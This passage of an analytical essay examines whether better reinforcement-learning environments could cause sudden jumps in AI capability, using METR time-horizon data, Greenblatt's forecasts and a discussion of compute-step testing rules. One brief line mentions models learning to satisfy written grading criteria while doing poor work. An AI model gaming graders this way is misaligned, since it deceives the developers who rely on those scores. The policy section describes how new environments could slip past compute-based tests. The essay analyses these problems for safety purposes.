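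Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck, because a lab without good ones risks wasting much of its reinforcement-learning compute. They cite the AI researcher Kevin Lu, who sees increasing the supply of environments as a central challenge for further progress. Erdil and colleagues similarly argue that tasks and compute are complements.

Removing a bottleneck can produce a sudden gain. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute to train on 100,000 tasks but has only 40,000 good ones. If it obtains the other 60,000 at once, it can do two and a half times as much useful training with the same compute. After that, further tasks add little until the laboratory has more compute.

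Whether this produces a visible jump depends on how quickly the tasks arrive. Barber and Denain's interviewees described slow work, such as managing contractors and repeatedly checking graders, and none of those quoted predicted a jump. Erdil and colleagues expected spending on tasks to rise along with spending on compute, which would also make the gains gradual.

Some people argued that laboratories had so far trained on poor environments, so progress would accelerate sharply once they obtained good ones. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025) that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He expected them to remain important, but only to keep progress on its existing path.

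Greenblatt's main reason was that a steady trend is made up of many separate advances. Each looks dramatic to the people working on it, and progress would slow if such advances stopped coming. He also argued that even if laboratories had only recently begun to take environments seriously, they would have taken the staff and money from other work that was nearly as productive. He accepted that a jump would follow if laboratories had captured little of the value of good environments and if such environments were a much better investment than the alternatives, but he saw little public evidence for either condition.

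He did not rule out a break in the trend. He counted perhaps two very large breaks in AI over about 20 years. The first was deep learning at scale, starting with the image classifier AlexNet, and the second was large-scale pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He gave this rate of roughly one per decade as part of his reason for not putting a very low probability on the full automation of AI research within a few years. A breakthrough in building environments could also push progress above the trend, but he thought it probably would not happen.

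Greenblatt also offers a way to judge how much a better collection would have to contribute. He estimates that a fourfold increase in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. If each doubling is worth the same amount, then

months of progress = 3 × log₂(compute-equivalent gain)

The gains estimated from He and colleagues' budget comparisons, equivalent to 1.4 to 2 times the compute, would put a laboratory about one and a half to three months ahead. New environments would have to be as useful as 16 times the compute to put it a full year ahead. The conversion is rough because He and colleagues studied small models, while Greenblatt was writing about frontier training as a whole. The advantage in the small-model experiments also grew with the budget, so it could be larger at the frontier.

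The two positions are compatible. Environments can constantly limit progress even as their supply steadily improves, in which case a laboratory would have to keep improving its environments to stay on trend. The disagreement is over whether some laboratory could suddenly obtain far better environments than the trend would predict. Models that build environments could allow this, but Greenblatt expected their contribution to grow gradually, since they would help people build mediocre environments well before they could build excellent ones alone.

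### Progress through November 2026

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in its original data.

Growth then sped up to about tenfold per year, from threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 3.6 and 7.6 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Some of these abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI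 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The commentary attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this stage takes up a sizable share of compute. A developer can expand reinforcement learning with little additional compute at first, but not indefinitely. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100.

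Single releases have sometimes looked like jumps. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, but noted that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the expected horizon was about eight hours, well within that range, so the result could have been a real jump, ordinary progress or even no progress.

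The general pace of progress is easier to establish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

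*EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance paper, measures how quickly agents improve while working on a task for 12 hours or more. It reports that this speed doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that he had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster. He raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. His reasons included having underestimated environments, but also a planned increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and better software for organising agents' work.

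The record is evidence against a forecast of unchanged growth. It fits a series of gains, some of them probably from environments, that together produced a faster trend. It doesn't show that good environments suddenly arrived and caused a jump.

### Why the gains cannot be divided up

A laboratory usually increases its compute and its stock of environments at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a score rises by *a* points whenever compute doubles and by *b* points whenever the number of good environments doubles. If both double from each release to the next, only the sum *a* + *b* can be estimated from the scores. A rise of ten points per release is equally consistent with nine points from compute and one from environments, or one from compute and nine from environments.

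Separating the effect of environments from that of compute would require releases in which the two grew at different rates. Few developers publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and published environment counts use incompatible units. Improvements to the base model, training method and harness add further unknowns.

Even complete records might not determine how much of a gain came from each input. If doubling compute alone adds two points, doubling environments alone adds two, and doubling both adds ten, then six of the ten points come from the combination. How to divide those six between compute and environments is a matter of convention. Such interactions are likely to be common if Erdil and colleagues are right that each input makes the other more valuable.

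AI models' own work on research makes it even harder to separate the causes of recent progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of progress, but attributes part of the recent acceleration to progress becoming easier, citing reinforcement learning as an example. A larger contribution from AI labour would leave less of the acceleration to be explained by easier progress. The two causes also overlap, because AI labour can produce better environments.

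Access to a laboratory helps less than one might expect. METR examined confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could help other developers. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Details of training environments would help a competitor, but the published summary does not identify them as redacted.

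### Work that is hard to grade

Environments can only train models to do things that a grader can recognise as success, which limits how general a jump in capability could be. A developer can check a program with tests thousands of times a day, but may need months to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result matters for the supply of environments because an evaluation has much the same parts as a training task. Models can already write many working environments, but deciding which ones are worth having is harder.

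Greenblatt found an equally uneven pattern in software. He estimated that models' time horizon on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times longer. Easy checking gives the developer a reliable reward during training, and it also lets the finished model write tests and keep correcting its own mistakes. He thinks performance drops most when the model can no longer check its own work, even if the developer still can. Some of the success on easily checked tasks therefore comes from extra work the model does when it is used, and better training environments would not produce the same result on other tasks.

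In his view, models' judgement improves mainly through pretraining or through reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and it transfers poorly between fields. He estimated that pretraining progresses at perhaps a third to a half of the overall pace. If he is right, a new collection of coding environments could make models much better at coding but barely better at most work that relies heavily on judgement.

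Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. On this view, even a sudden improvement in spreadsheet work would spread only as fast as companies changed their procedures and learned to check the results. This is a reason to expect delayed economic effects in ordinary use, but it offers less protection against misuse by a small group, which doesn't need a whole industry to reorganise.

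Some evidence suggests that benchmarks already overstate practical ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is partly due to internal work being messier than benchmark tasks, but training a model on tidy, checkable tasks would also produce a gap like this.

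A stronger view, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is that if developers must pay experts to build examples and environments for each skill, models still lack the general ability to learn that a person brings to a new job. The narrow gains in the MiniMax comparison fit this argument, but other experiments found transfer between environments, so models do not need separate practice for every skill.

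Developers are also becoming able to grade more kinds of work. MiniMax's largest gain was on Finance Modeling Pro, which uses criteria written by experts instead of a single correct answer. For office tasks without an automatic check, MiniMax compared several attempts in pairs and then filtered them against detailed criteria. Better graders could therefore open a new field to reinforcement learning quite quickly, as long as models do not learn to satisfy the written criteria while doing poor work.

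### Small steps and separate tests

AI developers can make their work safer by proceeding in small steps and testing each model before training a stronger one. OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits, with perplexity as a possible measure, follows this idea. A policy that defines the steps by compute assumes that a small increase in FLOP brings a small increase in capability. This is reasonable when everything else stays the same, but a developer can change its environments within a single step.

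Suppose a rule requires new tests whenever total training compute grows by 10%. For a base model like MiniMax's, that is about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for roughly 20 to 27 reinforcement-learning runs with as many tokens as Xiaomi's. The developer could add environments for finance, office work and repository building, one after another, without triggering new tests.

Greenblatt's conversion equates 10% more effective compute with about 12 days of progress. If the developer also introduced environments with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.7, the combined step would be worth nearly 12 weeks. These figures are illustrative, but they show how two steps with the same increase in FLOP could differ several-fold in the progress they produce. Smaller compute steps would not prevent this, because the developer could still introduce the new environments within a single step.

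A rule could instead require tests both when compute grows and when a developer adds a new family of tasks, a large number of new worlds or a substantially different grader. Developers know when they make such changes, so the rule would not require measuring the environments' value exactly. Regulators would still have to define "new family" clearly enough that a company could not classify cybersecurity training as more coding.

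A developer could also change one input at a time by training with the new environments at the old compute budget, testing the model, and then increasing compute. This would show which change caused a gain and give the developer time to respond before combining the two. The extra run might be affordable when reinforcement learning costs a small fraction of pretraining, but it would delay a release, and a developer in close competition would have a strong incentive to skip it.

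The tests also have to cover the newly trained work. M2.7 improved on M2.5 by an average of only 1.5 points on the three software-repair tests in MiniMax's comparison, and its MMLU-Pro score fell. The 23-point gain was in financial modelling, so an evaluator who ran only the other tests would have missed it. If a developer adds environments for finding software vulnerabilities, evaluators should test hacking ability first, using software that the model did not see in training. They still need a broad set of other tests, because practice in one environment sometimes helps or harms performance in another that looks quite different.

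Very small steps create a statistical problem too. If two models each attempt a separate set of n tasks and succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√(0.5 / n)

When two models each attempt 100 tasks and score near 50%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about seven percentage points, so even a 13-point gain would be less than two standard errors. For a five-point gain to equal two standard errors, each model would need about 800 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks, or several attempts at each, reduces the number of tasks needed. Without enough tasks, a developer could test a long series of models and find no significant change between any model and the next. Comparing each new model with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed older model would reveal the accumulated gain.

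Judgement and research ability are harder to test this way for the same reason they are harder to train. An evaluator may have only a few suitable tasks, each taking an expert days to grade, so a real gain could go unnoticed for several steps.
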